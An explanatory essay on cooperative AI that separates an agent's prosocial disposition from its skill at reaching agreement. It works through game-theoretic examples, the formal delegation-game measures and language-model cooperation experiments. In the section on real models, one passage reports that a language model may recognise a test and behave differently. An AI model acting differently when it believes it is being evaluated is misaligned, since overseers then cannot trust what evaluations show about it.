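# Cooperative Intelligence and Prosocial Disposition in AI Agents

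## Willingness to help and skill at reaching agreement

Cooperative AI is the study of how people, machines and organisations can improve their joint welfare. Much of it concerns AI agents, which are systems that act on behalf of a person or organisation, called their principal. Today these agents are usually built on large language models. They increasingly deal with other agents whose principals want different things, and the outcome depends partly on two properties of an agent. Its prosocial disposition is its tendency to give weight to others' interests when it chooses. Its cooperative intelligence is its ability to find and secure mutual gains across many settings and partners, where a mutual gain is a change that leaves every party better off than it would otherwise be. The component skills of cooperative intelligence, such as modelling a partner or making a credible promise, are called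 cooperative capabilities.

In everyday speech, calling a colleague "cooperative" implies both that they are willing to help and that they are good to work with. *Cooperation as a Black Box* (2025) points out a similar ambiguity in studies of multi-agent systems, which use "coordination" and "cooperation" interchangeably. It argues that this ambiguity brings moral interpretations into how researchers design and evaluate those systems. A reader may then credit an agent with goodwill when it only matched its partner's move.

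### Four agents and one deal

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have agreed on the price of an order but have two terms left to settle: whether the seller will deliver a month early and whether the buyer will pay a month early. Each term is all or nothing. Either concession would cost the firm making it $2,000 and be worth $8,000 to the other firm. If both firms make their concessions, each gains $6,000. If only one does, it loses $2,000 and the other gains $8,000. If neither does, neither gains or loses anything.

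This is a mixed-motive setting, one in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both firms prefer the exchange to nothing, but each would most like to receive a favour and give none. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places such settings in the broad middle between pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the others, and pure conflict, where one party's gain always goes with another's loss. Pure conflict is rare. Of the 144 distinct games possible when two players have two options each and rank the outcomes from best to worst, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet much of the best-known AI work on games up to 2020 concerned chess, go and two-player poker, which are games of pure conflict.

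The exchange of favours lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. Both one-sided outcomes also lie on it, because the firm that is $2,000 down could recover only at the other's expense. Doing nothing lies below the frontier. An outcome on the frontier wastes nothing but may be unfair, and ranking the outcomes on it requires another standard. One such standard is joint welfare, which combines the parties' payoffs into one number. Here that number is the average, which is $6,000 for the exchange, $3,000 for either one-sided outcome and zero for no change.

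Two other kinds of agent might act as the buyer, facing an ordinary seller that signs only deals that benefit it. A willing but unskilled agent cares a good deal about the seller but understands little about it. It assumes that early delivery would be a heavy burden, so out of consideration it never asks. It also fails to consider that the seller might want its money sooner, and neither firm gains anything. A skilled but selfish agent gives the seller's interests no weight. It would gladly take early delivery for nothing, but it sees that the seller would refuse, so it finds out what the seller wants and offers early payment in return. Each firm gains $6,000, though the buyer offers the seller a gain only to secure its own.

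An agent that is both willing to help and skilled at reaching agreement signs the same contract. An agent that is neither demands early delivery, offers nothing, never learns what the seller wants, and ends at zero, like the considerate but unskilled agent.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the supply deal one contract bound both firms. Without it, each firm decides alone whether to do its favour, and the same payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a situation in which individual incentives work against a mutual gain. In its usual form two players choose at the same moment either to cooperate or to defect. With commonly used numbers, and player A's payoff first, the game looks like this:

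| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. It is also the only one of the four outcomes below the Pareto frontier, and it has the lowest joint welfare, at 1 compared with 2.5 for one-sided defection and 3 for mutual cooperation.

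In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates gets 3 points with a partner like itself. Against a defector it gets 0, when defecting too would have earned it 1. The defector gets 5, compared with the 1 it would get against another defector. Researchers call this weakness exploitability, meaning how much a selfish partner can gain at an agent's expense.

More goodwill does not solve this problem. Suppose an agent maximises its own payoff plus *w* times its partner's. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores 3 + 3*w* and defecting scores 5, so the agent cooperates if *w* is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating scores 5*w* and defecting scores 1 + *w*, so it cooperates if *w* is above one quarter. An agent with a weight above two thirds therefore cooperates with everyone and is the exploitable agent just described. An agent with a weight of one half cooperates with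 defectors and defects against cooperators. No value of *w* makes an agent cooperate with cooperators and guard against defectors, which is the policy most principals would presumably want. That policy requires the agent to make its cooperation conditional on its partner's, and its ability to do so depends on its skill and the surrounding rules.

### Where the distinction comes from

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* is largely about skill at reaching agreement. Dafoe and colleagues take agents' fundamental preferences "as given" and leave shaping them to alignment research, which tries to make a machine's preferences what its human principal intends. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a principal and its agent, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between several principals whose preferences all count. An agent could therefore serve its principal faithfully and still fail to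 reach agreement with an agent that faithfully serves someone else.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" divides the means of cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding covers predicting the consequences of actions and the behaviour, beliefs and preferences of others. In the paper's example, two researchers are choosing a topic. One strictly prefers topic C and would like to work with the other, who is happy with either topic as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher does not know her colleague's preference, she may choose topic D, and the payoffs drop from 1 each to 0 for her and 0.5 for the colleague. Selfishness plays no part in this loss. Even if she were more generous, she would do the same damage if she wrongly believed that her colleague loved D and chose it for the colleague's sake.

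Communication matters when understanding the payoffs is not enough. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who both go after the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes after it alone gets −1.2, and anyone who hunts hare gets 0. A hunter therefore needs to be about 55% sure that the other will hunt stag before it is worth trying. Saying "stag" can supply that confidence, because a hunter whose partner believes the announcement does best by following through. Talk helps less when interests conflict. If two drivers are heading towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, both can announce that they will drive straight on, and neither has much reason to believe the other.

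Dafoe and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma again to illustrate commitment, the ability to make credible promises or threats. When one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best choice is to cooperate. Contracts can have a similar effect. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, includes contracts in which players commit to sharing part of what they gain from another's costly cooperation. Suppose a lone defector in the matrix above owed the cooperator 3 of its 5 points. Against a cooperator, defecting would then yield 2 points and cooperating 3. Against a defector, cooperating would yield 3 points and defecting 1. Two purely selfish players would therefore both cooperate if they could enforce the contract.

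Institutions are the rules, norms and authorities that govern a game. In road traffic, for example, a well-chosen congestion charge can leave drivers as a group better off than they would be if each chose a route without it. Institutions fit less well than the other three headings in an assessment of an individual agent, because the credit for reducing a city's traffic belongs to whoever designed the charge. An agent can still show skill by proposing a good rule or using one well.

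In 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors took the case to a wider readership in a comment in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), the comment's main call is for a science of cooperative intelligence, "the ability to promote mutually beneficial joint action". The commentators thought such intelligence unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. A Google DeepMind paper, *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), makes a related argument about much stronger systems. It argues that developers who train an agent to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback fail to account for how deploying it changes everyone else's behaviour. Both are arguments about what to expect, and only tests of actual models can settle whether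 general ability brings cooperative intelligence with it.

The *Nature* comment has six authors, four of whom are trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a $15 million philanthropic commitment. The Foundation defines cooperative intelligence as the skills required for promoting cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and admits that the concept needs more work. It invites research proposals in two areas. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* covers what a system can do. The Foundation warns that many of these capabilities are dual-use. For example, an agent that can bind itself to a promise can use the same skill to bind itself to a threat. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* covers what a system tends to do. Its examples are valuing a certain concept of fairness, seeking influence over other agents,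 and vengefulness or spite, so "propensity" is a wider term than prosocial disposition. Some propensities can also be helpful or harmful depending on the setting. A readiness to punish, for example, may deter cheats in one setting and prolong a feud in another.

### Why cooperativeness is not altruism

The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes a propensity to cooperate from pure altruism, because an agent that always cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemmas could be exploited and would therefore be unlikely to be deployed in most real-world scenarios. The foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of a course for newcomers to the field, asks students whether they would choose an assistant that always prioritises the common good or one that prioritises what is best for them. The foundation expects most people and companies to want the agent that negotiates good deals for them and protects their interests.

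Repeated play allows for strategies between always cooperating and always defecting. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 against a constant defector, which earns 50. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, loses the first round to the same defector and defects from then on, earning 9 against 14. With a copy of itself, it earns 3 every round, as an unconditional cooperator would. Tit-for-tat gives up nothing with cooperative partners and loses little to a defector, and a purely selfish agent could adopt it.

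The Foundation's point about which agents people will use seems right, but it does not show that skill plus self-interest is enough. A self-interested negotiator has reason to satisfy the parties whose consent it needs and may neglect everyone else. If the seller can deliver early only by delaying another customer's order, the two gains of $6,000 leave out that customer's loss, and a selfish agent has no reason to look for it. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues for giving AI systems "proactive prosocial drives", meaning a tendency to benefit people other than the user, even when this makes them slightly less helpful to the user. The proposal is deliberately modest. Its proponents do not want systems that ultimately pursue some conception of the good in everything they do, and people might well still use an agent with so limited a drive.

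Prosocial disposition may also matter within an agreement. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) study mechanism design, the theory of writing rules that align individual with collective objectives. They prove that when contracts cannot distinguish all the relevant contingencies, no common mechanism can eliminate all the welfare loss. Agents that weigh others' welfare alongside their own can close the gap, and the paper also reports benefits from prosociality in experiments with language models. Those experiments support a narrower conclusion than the theorem does, because the prosocial agents were models with an added system prompt telling them to maximise group welfare, according to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), which builds on the result. The experiments show what a prosocial instruction can do, but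 not how much weight a model gives to others without one.

### What a single outcome leaves open

In the supply deal, the skilled negotiators signed the same contract whether they were selfish or caring, while the caring but unskilled agent and the agent with neither property got nothing. An observer who sees only the result can therefore infer something about an agent's skill but nothing about its goodwill. A refusal is also ambiguous, because it may come from an agent that does not care, one that missed the gain, or a skilled one that rightly turned down terms worse than its alternative. A second trial with a different partner would help tell the agents apart. The table adds a careless seller that agrees to anything and never asks for early payment itself. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with the buyer's first.

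| Buyer's agent | Ordinary seller | Careless seller |
|---|---|---|
| Willing but unskilled | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Skilled but selfish | 6, 6 | 8, −2 |
| Both properties | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Neither property | 0, 0 | 8, −2 |

Neither column alone distinguishes all four agents, but each agent has a different pair of results. The agent that is both caring and skilled offers early payment, although the careless seller never asked for it. The agent that is neither caring nor skilled finally gets what it demanded.

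Real models are harder to classify than these four. Cecilia Elena Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, lists reasons why a language model's choice in a cooperation game may not reveal a stable property. Changing the wording without changing the game can change the choice. The classic games probably occur in the training data, so a model may be repeating a familiar answer. It may also recognise a test and behave differently. A model that is bad at pursuing goals may "cooperate" only because it didn't work out that defecting would benefit it, and Tilli warns that such strategic incompetence could give false reassurance. Richer, more realistic scenarios make it harder to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.

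Tilli proposes examining agents one property at a time, each across many different tasks, and studying separately how each property affects the outcome when agents interact. She lists altruism among an agent's motives and actively searching for improvements that benefit everyone under strategic intelligence, so willingness to help and skill at reaching agreement are separate entries. She concedes that the method depends on choosing and defining the right properties, and she would keep simulated encounters to check whether agents with known properties behave together as predicted. A later paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds that some of the relevant properties appear only in relation to other agents, so testing a model by itself will miss them.

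## Formal measures of shared aims and joint skill

Tilli's plan to examine an agent's properties one at a time requires definitions that distinguish those properties. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers four such definitions. A delegation game has equal numbers of principals and agents, and each principal leaves every decision to its own agent. An agent may want something different from its principal, so each outcome has separate payoffs for the agent and the principal.

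In their example, two self-driving cars carry one passenger each. Each car chooses between the autobahn (route A) and a beachfront road (route B). Route A is worth 6 points to a car and route B 2. If both cars choose the same road, each loses 3 points to congestion on A or 2 on B. The passengers have their own views about speed and comfort. The table lists the value for Car 1 or its passenger first, with averages in brackets.

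| Routes of Car 1 and Car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 3, 3 (3) | 2, 3 (2.5) |
| A and B | 6, 2 (4) | 3, 3 (3) |
| B and A | 2, 6 (4) | 4, 6 (5) |
| B and B | 0, 0 (0) | 3, 0 (1.5) |

A selfish car does better on the autobahn (A) whatever the other car does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other is also there, and 6 instead of 0 if the other is on the beachfront. Two selfish cars therefore both take the autobahn and get 3 each. If they split up they average 4, but on a single trip the car on the beachfront gets only 2, less than the 3 it would get in the jam. Both cars gain from splitting up only if they take turns on the autobahn or toss a coin for it, so that each can expect 4.

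Car 1's passenger never does better on the autobahn than on the beachfront. If Car 1 takes the autobahn, it fails to act on its passenger's preferences, which Sourbut and colleagues call a control problem. Cars that cause a jam have a cooperation problem, even if each is doing what its own passenger wants. Either problem can come from poor alignment, where the players want different things, or from poor capability, where they are bad at getting what they want. This gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

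### The four measures

Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Raw payoffs are no good for this, because multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, changes none of its choices. Sourbut and colleagues therefore subtract a central value from each player's payoffs and divide the results by their overall size. If *û* and *u* are the principal's and the agent's payoffs after this step, and ‖ ‖ stands for the same measure of size, individual alignment is

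IA = 1 − ½‖*û* − *u*‖

It equals 1 when the two have identical preferences and 0 when they have opposite ones. For the cars, the central value is the midpoint of a player's range of payoffs, and the size is the largest absolute value. Going down the table, Car 1's payoffs become 0, 1, −⅓ and −1, while its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest difference is 4/3, in the row where Car 1 has the beachfront to itself, so Car 1's individual alignment is 1/3, while Car 2's is 5/6. Sourbut and colleagues chose this measure of size because it gives clean numbers. However, it can score preferences 0 even when they are not exact opposites, so their general definition requires a stricter measure, such as straight-line distance.

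Individual capability is how well an agent pursues its own goals, whatever they are, given what the others do. It is

IC = 1 − *ε*

where *ε* is the share of the distance between the agent's worst and best responses that it fails to cover. With Car 2 on the autobahn, Car 1 can get 2 or 3. If it takes the autobahn nine times in ten it averages 2.9, so *ε* is 0.1 and its individual capability is 0.9.

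Collective alignment compares the agents with one another. Imagine an extra agent whose only aim is to promote joint welfare, and let *μ* be its payoffs, put on a comparable scale. Collective alignment depends on how far each real agent is from this imaginary one:

CA = 1 − Σ *λᵢ*‖*μ* − *uᵢ*‖

The weights *λᵢ* add up to 1 and are larger for agents with stronger preferences. The measure equals 1 only if all agents have identical preferences, and 0 if their interests exactly cancel out. Each car is 2/3 away from the imaginary agent, so their collective alignment is 1/3. The cars share some interests, since neither wants both cars on the beachfront, but each wants the empty autobahn for itself.

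Collective capability is how much the agents gain by working together. Its baseline is the joint welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, *W₀*. If *Wₘₐₓ* is the best achievable joint welfare, and agents that make no individual mistakes can be relied on for *W*, then

CC = (*W* − *W₀*) / (*Wₘₐₓ* − *W₀*)

For the two cars, *W₀* is 3 and *Wₘₐₓ* is 4. They score 0 if they always meet in the jam, 1 if they always split up, and 0.5 if their joint welfare averages 3.5. Individual mistakes can lower the starting point from *W₀* to *Wₑ*, the joint welfare in the worst outcome consistent with mistakes of that size. The formula then measures the agents' gain from *Wₑ*, still as a share of *Wₘₐₓ* − *W₀*.

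Sourbut and colleagues deliberately leave open how the agents achieve the gain, whether through commitments, communication, norms or institutions. Two cars that agree to take turns score 1, and so do two cars that obey a traffic system assigning each a road. The score therefore measures the agents together with the arrangements around them.

The score also measures joint welfare, which can rise without every party gaining. If the cars split up on a single trip, without taking turns or tossing a coin, they score 1 although one of them is worse off than in the jam. Sourbut and colleagues describe cooperative success as mutual gains, perhaps relative to a non-cooperative baseline. They justify using welfare by its close connection with the Pareto frontier. An outcome that maximises joint welfare always lies on the frontier, and nearly every point on the frontier maximises some weighted version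 of joint welfare. But one-sided outcomes can lie on the frontier too, so an evaluation of cooperative intelligence should check each party's payoff as well as the average.

### What the principals need

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures can vary independently, so that with any three held fixed, the fourth can take any value from 0 to 1. The two capabilities can vary because agents can play the same game well or badly. To vary individual alignment, the proof keeps the agents' payoffs and changes the principals'; to vary collective alignment, it changes both. This logical independence leaves open the empirical question of whether current language models that care more about others are also better or worse at finding agreements.

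Perfect control does not guarantee a good outcome. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that each serve their own principal perfectly, the only equilibrium can waste almost all of the available welfare. Sourbut and colleagues show that the same loss can occur even when the principals' interests barely conflict.

In the Traveller's Dilemma, two selfish agents want nearly the same outcomes but still do badly. In the usual version, an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. It pays both travellers the lower claim, with a $2 bonus for whoever made it and a $2 deduction for the other. If both claim $100, both get $100. But either could then get $101 by claiming $99, the other would do better by claiming $98, and the same reasoning leads both down to $2, the only Nash equilibrium. Although their payoffs never differ by more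 than $4, two perfectly capable selfish agents end up with $2 each when they could have had $100.

In Sourbut and colleagues' version of the game, collective alignment and the share of welfare lost both approach 1 as the number of possible claims grows. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites their paper, among others, for the claim that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives may still produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". The result shows that such games exist, but not how often deployed agents will encounter them.

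The paper's main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' loss *L*, the difference between the best joint welfare they could have had and what their agents obtained for them. With *n* principals,

*L* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m̂ᵢ*(1 − IA*ᵢ*) + *r*[(*W₀* − *Wₑ*) + (1 − CC)(*Wₘₐₓ* − *W₀*)] + *R*

The first sum is the loss from misaligned agents. Each agent's shortfall in individual alignment is weighted more heavily if its principal has stronger preferences, *m̂ᵢ*. The constant *K* converts distances between preferences into differences in payoff. The sum is zero if every agent wants what its principal wants.

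The difference *W₀* − *Wₑ* is the loss from individual mistakes. It may be small, but Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which the exact equilibrium gives everyone their ideal payoff, while a slight tolerance for error admits an outcome close to the worst possible. Small errors can do much more harm when several agents respond to one another than when one agent acts alone.

The product (1 − CC)(*Wₘₐₓ* − *W₀*) is the joint gain the agents failed to secure. It is 1 point per car when both are stuck on the autobahn and zero when they split up. The factor *r* converts losses on the agents' payoff scale into losses on the principals' scale.

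The remainder *R* covers what Sourbut and colleagues call calibration, the problem that agents may weigh the principals differently from how the principals' joint welfare weighs them. Across the four outcomes, the payoffs of Car 1's passenger vary by 2 points and those of Car 2's passenger by 6. Both cars' payoffs vary by 6, so cars that maximise their own total treat the passengers' stakes as equal, although Car 2's passenger has three times as much to gain or lose. *R* can be zero if the agents weigh their principals correctly or if all the agents have identical preferences. Without one of these conditions, even perfectly aligned and capable agents are guaranteed only to reach an outcome on the principals' Pareto frontier, and that outcome may heavily favour some principals over others.

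Since the theorem gives only an upper bound, agents that do badly on these measures may still produce a good result. The two cars score 4 on average whichever one takes the beachfront, but their passengers average 5 if Car 1 takes it and only 3 if Car 2 does. The cars' own preferences don't favour the better arrangement, so the passengers would get it only by luck.

Low collective alignment can also prevent agents from all getting their favourite outcomes, however skilled they are. Each car's favourite outcome is worth 6 points to it, but the cars cannot both have the autobahn to themselves, so the best achievable average is 4, a gap of 2 points. Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper bound on this gap too, and the bound shrinks to zero as collective alignment rises to 1.

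### Estimating the measures from behaviour

To see how the measures combine, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each. They held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, using 25 games at each step, and averaged the principals' welfare over the outcomes that agents with the chosen capabilities could reach. The principals did better as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to about a thousand outcomes, although the theoretical ceilings became looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were lower.

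The agents in these simulations did not learn or make decisions. The program selected outcomes that matched the capability it had assigned, so a positive effect of capability was more or less built in. The simulations are a useful check on the mathematics, but I would not read their ranking of alignment above capability as a finding about language models.

 

Recovering the measures from a record of what agents did is harder. Sourbut and colleagues assume that the record lists outcomes and every player's payoffs. Alignment is then fairly simple to estimate, because the evaluator can compare the players' payoffs across the recorded outcomes. Estimating capability requires a comparison with outcomes the agents could have reached but did not. For example, if two skilled cars always split up, the evaluator never sees the jam and cannot tell how much they gained by avoiding it. The same problem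 arises when two unskilled cars always meet in the jam, because the record omits the outcome that would show the 4 points they missed.

The evaluator also has to observe the agents alone and together, where "alone" means that each agent pursues its own payoff while the others' behaviour is fixed. Suppose Car 2 is on the autobahn and Car 1 takes the beachfront because it is Car 2's turn. Car 1 gets a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3. This is its worst available response, so judged on that trip only, its individual capability would be 0. Solo trials would show that Car 1 can get the higher payoff, but not that it can take turns.

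Even with both kinds of observation, and payoffs that are never negative, Sourbut and colleagues obtain only upper limits. Collective capability can be no higher than the lowest joint welfare in the record divided by the highest, if the record covers everything agents of that capability might do. Two cars with a collective capability of 0 might sometimes split up by chance, so a full record would contain averages of 3 and 4 and give a limit of 0.75. If the cars only met in the jam, the same calculation would give 1. In tests on 100 random games of various sizes, the estimates of alignment were far more accurate than those of capability.

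Alignment had an advantage in those tests because the record included the agents' payoffs, which nobody can look up for a language model. An evaluator who sees Car 1 on the beachfront has to consider that it may be taking its turn, may care about Car 2, or may have chosen badly. Experimenters can make these explanations easier to separate by controlling what each agent has to do. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) does this to distinguish agents that withhold help from agents that fail to carry out their tasks.

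### When the agents care about each other

Collective alignment is a property of a game, so it does not measure an agent's prosocial disposition. Two selfish investors with equal shares in the same company have identical preferences about its profits, so their collective alignment is 1. A generous agent remains generous when it moves to a game with a hostile partner, even though collective alignment may be low there.

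The natural way to add goodwill to a delegation game is to change the agents' payoffs so that each agent gives some weight to the other's payoff. This creates a different game, with different equilibria and a different baseline for collective capability. Sourbut and colleagues do not work this out for their two-car example, so the figures below are an extension of it and not results from the paper.

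Suppose each car cares only about the other's payoff. Car 1 then helps Car 2 most by taking the other road, which gives Car 2 6 points instead of 3 if it is on the autobahn, and 2 instead of 0 if it is on the beachfront. Both cars would be content with either way of splitting up, but they have no way to agree on who goes where. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each takes the autobahn with some probability *p*. Taking the autobahn gives the other car 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, and taking the beachfront gives it 6*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.4, and each car then averages 2.4. The two selfless cars do worse than the selfish pair, largely because 36% of the time they both take the beachfront and get nothing.

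Cars that maximise joint welfare do slightly better than selfish cars. Taking A yields an average of 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and taking B yields 4*p*, so *p* is 0.8 and the cars average 3.2, still well short of 4. If each car instead adds *w* times the other's payoff to its own, this has no effect until *w* passes one third. The average in the worst equilibrium then climbs to 3.2 at *w* = 1. It drops below the selfish average of 3 only when *w* exceeds 3, where each car cares more than three times as much about the other's payoff as about its own.

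The change in baseline matters for measuring skill. Suppose an evaluator observes two cars that average 3.2 over many trips and assumes that neither makes individual mistakes. Their collective capability depends on what they want:

| What each car maximises | Worst equilibrium | Best average | Score for averaging 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 3 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Joint welfare | 3.2 | 4 | 0 |
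| The other car's payoff | 2.4 | 4 | 0.5 |

Selfish cars would need some coordination to reach 3.2, because they would have to split up on one trip in five, while cars that maximise joint welfare reach it without any coordination. An evaluator who does not know the cars' motives therefore cannot tell how much skill the result shows, even with a complete record of the payoffs in the table.

Goodwill can also make an agent less aligned with its principal. Suppose Car 1's passenger wants exactly what a selfish Car 1 would want. If the car maximises joint welfare instead, its individual alignment falls from 1 to 1/3 by the same measure. The theorem's upper bound on losses from misalignment rises, even though two passengers with such cars would average 3.2 instead of 3. A principal who looked only at individual alignment would reject a change that benefits both principals.

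Research on traffic and shared infrastructure had found similar effects of altruism well before delegation games. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) assume that each player minimises a weighted average of its own cost and the total cost. The weight on the total, *α*, runs from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for a fully altruistic one. They derive upper bounds on the price of anarchy, the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable cost. In games where the cost of a road rises steadily with the number of users, the bound is (5 + 4*α*)/(2 + *α*), which rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for full altruists. In games where players split the cost of the facilities they use, the bound grows indefinitely as *α* approaches 1.

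Altruism has this effect because it can make more outcomes stable, including bad ones, but it can also make better outcomes stable. For the same road games, the upper limit on the cost of the best equilibrium falls from twice the optimum to the optimum itself. The cars follow this pattern, since the selfish pair has one equilibrium, at 3, while the pair that maximises joint welfare has one at 3.2 and two at 4. Altruists therefore have more to gain from being able to coordinate.

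These are worst cases over whole classes of games, and Chen and colleagues stress that the increase is not universal. When players each choose one road from the same set and do not randomise, altruism improves even the worst equilibrium. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) reaches a favourable result for traffic with many drivers, each with a negligible effect, on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. It also notes that the inefficiency disappears if all drivers take account of their effect on total congestion. Whether goodwill is enough without coordination therefore depends a good deal on the game.

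The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difficulty most clearly. With the payoffs in the previous section, joint welfare is 1 in the worst equilibrium and 3 in the best outcome, so two agents that both cooperate have a collective capability of 1. But if each gives the other's payoff a weight above two thirds, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The baseline then equals the maximum, so skill cannot be measured. An evaluator who used the unweighted payoffs would mistake the agents' goodwill for perfect joint skill. The evaluator would also give 0.75 to a pair in which one player defects and the other cooperates, because their average payoff is 2.5, even though one player has exploited the other.

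Sourbut and colleagues also discuss a stricter way of modelling skill, which treats every means of cooperating as part of the game. Two players who can see a shared signal or sign a contract are playing a different game from two who cannot. On this view, the "only thing to do" in a true Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, and defecting is trivially the cooperative action. Players with better cooperative capabilities would not have been in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. Sourbut and colleagues do not use this approach for their measure because it mixes up collective alignment and collective capability.

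Their remark still matters for interpreting experiments. If two agents meet once and can neither communicate nor make binding commitments, an agent that cooperates may be generous, or it may show the strategic incompetence that Tilli warns about. Some decision theorists would add that it may have good reason to cooperate with an exact copy of itself. None of these explanations involves finding or securing an agreement. To show that skill, an agent needs a means of doing so, such as a channel for proposing turns on the autobahn or a contract that makes the other side's promise credible.

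## Cooperation rates in simple games

Researchers have tested many language models in games where the players cannot talk or make binding promises. A program describes the game to a model in words, asks it to choose an option, and does the same with the other player. It then adds both players' choices and payoffs to the prompt and asks again, often for ten rounds. Most researchers replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels such as J and F so that the words do not sway the model.

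The figure that usually comes out is a cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent picks the option labelled cooperative. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, write it as

*p* = (1/*r*) Σ I(*actionᵢ* = cooperate)

where *r* is the number of rounds so far and I is 1 if the agent cooperated in that round and 0 if it did not. Payoffs do not enter the formula, and neither do the partner's choices. Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, and each cooperates in five of them. Both have a rate of 0.5. If they cooperate in the same five rounds they earn 20 points each, but if they take turns exploiting each other they earn 25.

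The experimenter also decides which option to call cooperative, and the label can be misleading. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) includes a harsh Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while a lone defector gets 7 and its partner 0. Two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 each, so they do better than two who always cooperate, with half the cooperation rate. In another game, players harvest from a shared stock that collapses if they take more than 70 units in total. Affonso puts the social optimum "well below" that limit, but each player's payoff is its harvest, so their combined payoff is highest at exactly 70.

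### Defecting and taking turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2022 and 2023 play one another: GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. They played 1,224 games of ten rounds each, with two options per player. A model's score was its payoff divided by the most it could have earned if both players had made the choices best for it. GPT-4 scored 0.871 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and 0.798 in games where both players want to choose the same option but disagree on which.

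This score rewards self-interest. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Akata and colleagues studied most closely, mutual cooperation pays 8 each, mutual defection pays 5 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while its partner gets 0. Two players who always cooperate would each score 0.8, and a player who always defects against a constant cooperator would score 1.

GPT-4 never cooperated again with one scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Refusing to forgive this partner raises a player's own score, though it looks vindictive. A player that cooperates in round one and then defects nine times earns 90 points, compared with 72 if it cooperates in every round. The partner gets 10 points instead of 82, and the two players' average score falls from 77 to 50.

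GPT-4 might have expected more defections from its partner, so Akata and colleagues told it exactly what the partner would do. It defected in all ten rounds. This result bears on disposition. If an agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of *w*, cooperating with a known cooperator is worth 8 + 8*w* to it and defecting is worth 10, so it cooperates if *w* is above one quarter. If GPT-4 was choosing deliberately, it gave its partner's payoff less than a quarter of the weight it gave its own.

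However, GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. It resumed cooperating in round 3, according to Akata, Schulz and colleagues' preprint, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023). The added sentence didn't change the payoffs, but it may have changed what GPT-4 expected from its partner, or GPT-4 may have read it as a hint to be lenient. Either way, a weight inferred from one prompt may not hold under another.

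GPT-4 had a different problem in the Battle of the Sexes, where it failed to coordinate with a partner that took turns. In this game, a couple choose between football and ballet. If both go to football, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both go to the ballet, these payoffs are reversed. If they go to different places, both get nothing. People who play this repeatedly often settle into taking turns, so Akata and colleagues scripted a partner that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time and matched its partner in only half the rounds. Over ten rounds, it earned 50 points and its partner earned 35. If GPT-4 had alternated too, each would have earned 85.

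A purely selfish agent would want those extra 35 points, so ill will cannot explain the result. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's moves, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it only watched the game, but it did not use this information when it played. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 was holding out in the hope that its partner would give in, which would have been worth 100 points.

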